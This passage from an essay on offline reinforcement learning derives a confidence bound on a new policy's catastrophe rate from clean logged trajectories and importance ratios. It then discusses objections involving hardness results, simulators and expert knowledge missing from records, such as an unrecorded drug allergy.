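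Suppose n independent trajectories from the logging policy contain no catastrophe. If the policy's true catastrophe rate is p per trajectory, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is approximately a 95% upper confidence bound on the logging policy's rate. This bound follows from standard facts and is not a published theorem about offline learning.

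Now let C be the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under the new policy and under the logging policy. This is the largest importance weight. Adding up the probabilities of all catastrophic trajectories gives

$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{catastrophe}) \le C\,\Pr_{\pi_D}(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{3C}{n},$$

where the last step holds with 95% confidence. For n = 10,000 and C = 20, the bound is 0.6%, or one catastrophe in about 170 episodes. To show that the rate is at most one in a million with the same C, we would need 60 million clean trajectories.

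A ratio C of 20 already keeps the new policy close to the logging policy, because over twenty decisions it allows each action's probability to rise by only about 16%. If the doctors chose between two drugs by coin toss at every decision and the new policy always picks the same one, C is about a million, and 10,000 clean records give no useful bound.

The Markov condition can tighten the bound. If a catastrophe ends the episode and its probability depends only on the recorded state and action, the same argument works with expected visits instead of trajectories, and $C_\pi$ replaces C. In the one-state loop, this reduces the ratio from about a million to 2, and the bound for 10,000 clean trajectories becomes 0.06%. But $C_\pi$ is usually unknown. Both versions also assume that a catastrophe would appear in the data, but it may not if a crash destroys the robot and its log.

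### Objections

The hardness results describe the worst environment that meets their assumptions, so their lower bounds aren't forecasts for real environments, which may be much easier. In the bound by Liu and colleagues, increasing the best action's advantage from 0.01 to 0.25 reduces the term 1/Δ² from 10,000 to 16. They also identify nine combinations of conditions under which learning with partial coverage is possible, seven of them new. But serious failures also occur in environments that weren't contrived to produce them. Laroche and colleagues found such failures on a grid with 25 states, and Wang and colleagues found large evaluation errors on standard robot tasks. A team with one dataset also can't easily tell whether its problem is an easy one, because that depends on value functions and transitions it doesn't know. Good average results across many problems provide little reassurance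 when a single deployment could do serious harm.

For many machines, simulators and prior knowledge can supply the missing coverage, and Laroche and colleagues consider it typical to train a baseline in a simulator before improving it with real data. But the simulator must be accurate for actions that nobody has recorded. In the dosing example, a simulator that fits a straight line to the results at 20 mg and 40 mg would show no toxicity at 50 mg. A simulator based on toxicology might show it, because researchers had already observed the harm, perhaps in animals. That safety comes from knowledge gained in earlier experiments, not from the offline dataset.

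The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be that careful experts' logs are already safe.

This is largely right for a policy that stays close to what the experts do, and the methods that copy or compare against a baseline rely on it. But experts often avoid catastrophes by using information that the records omit. Suppose 1% of patients have a dangerous allergy to a drug. Doctors ask about it, never give the drug to those patients, and don't write the answer down. They give the drug to half of all patients, and 10,000 records contain no catastrophe. A policy that gives the drug to everyone appears to have a ratio of 2, so the calculation above puts its catastrophe rate below 0.06%. The true rate is 1%, because the real ratio is infinite for patients with the allergy.
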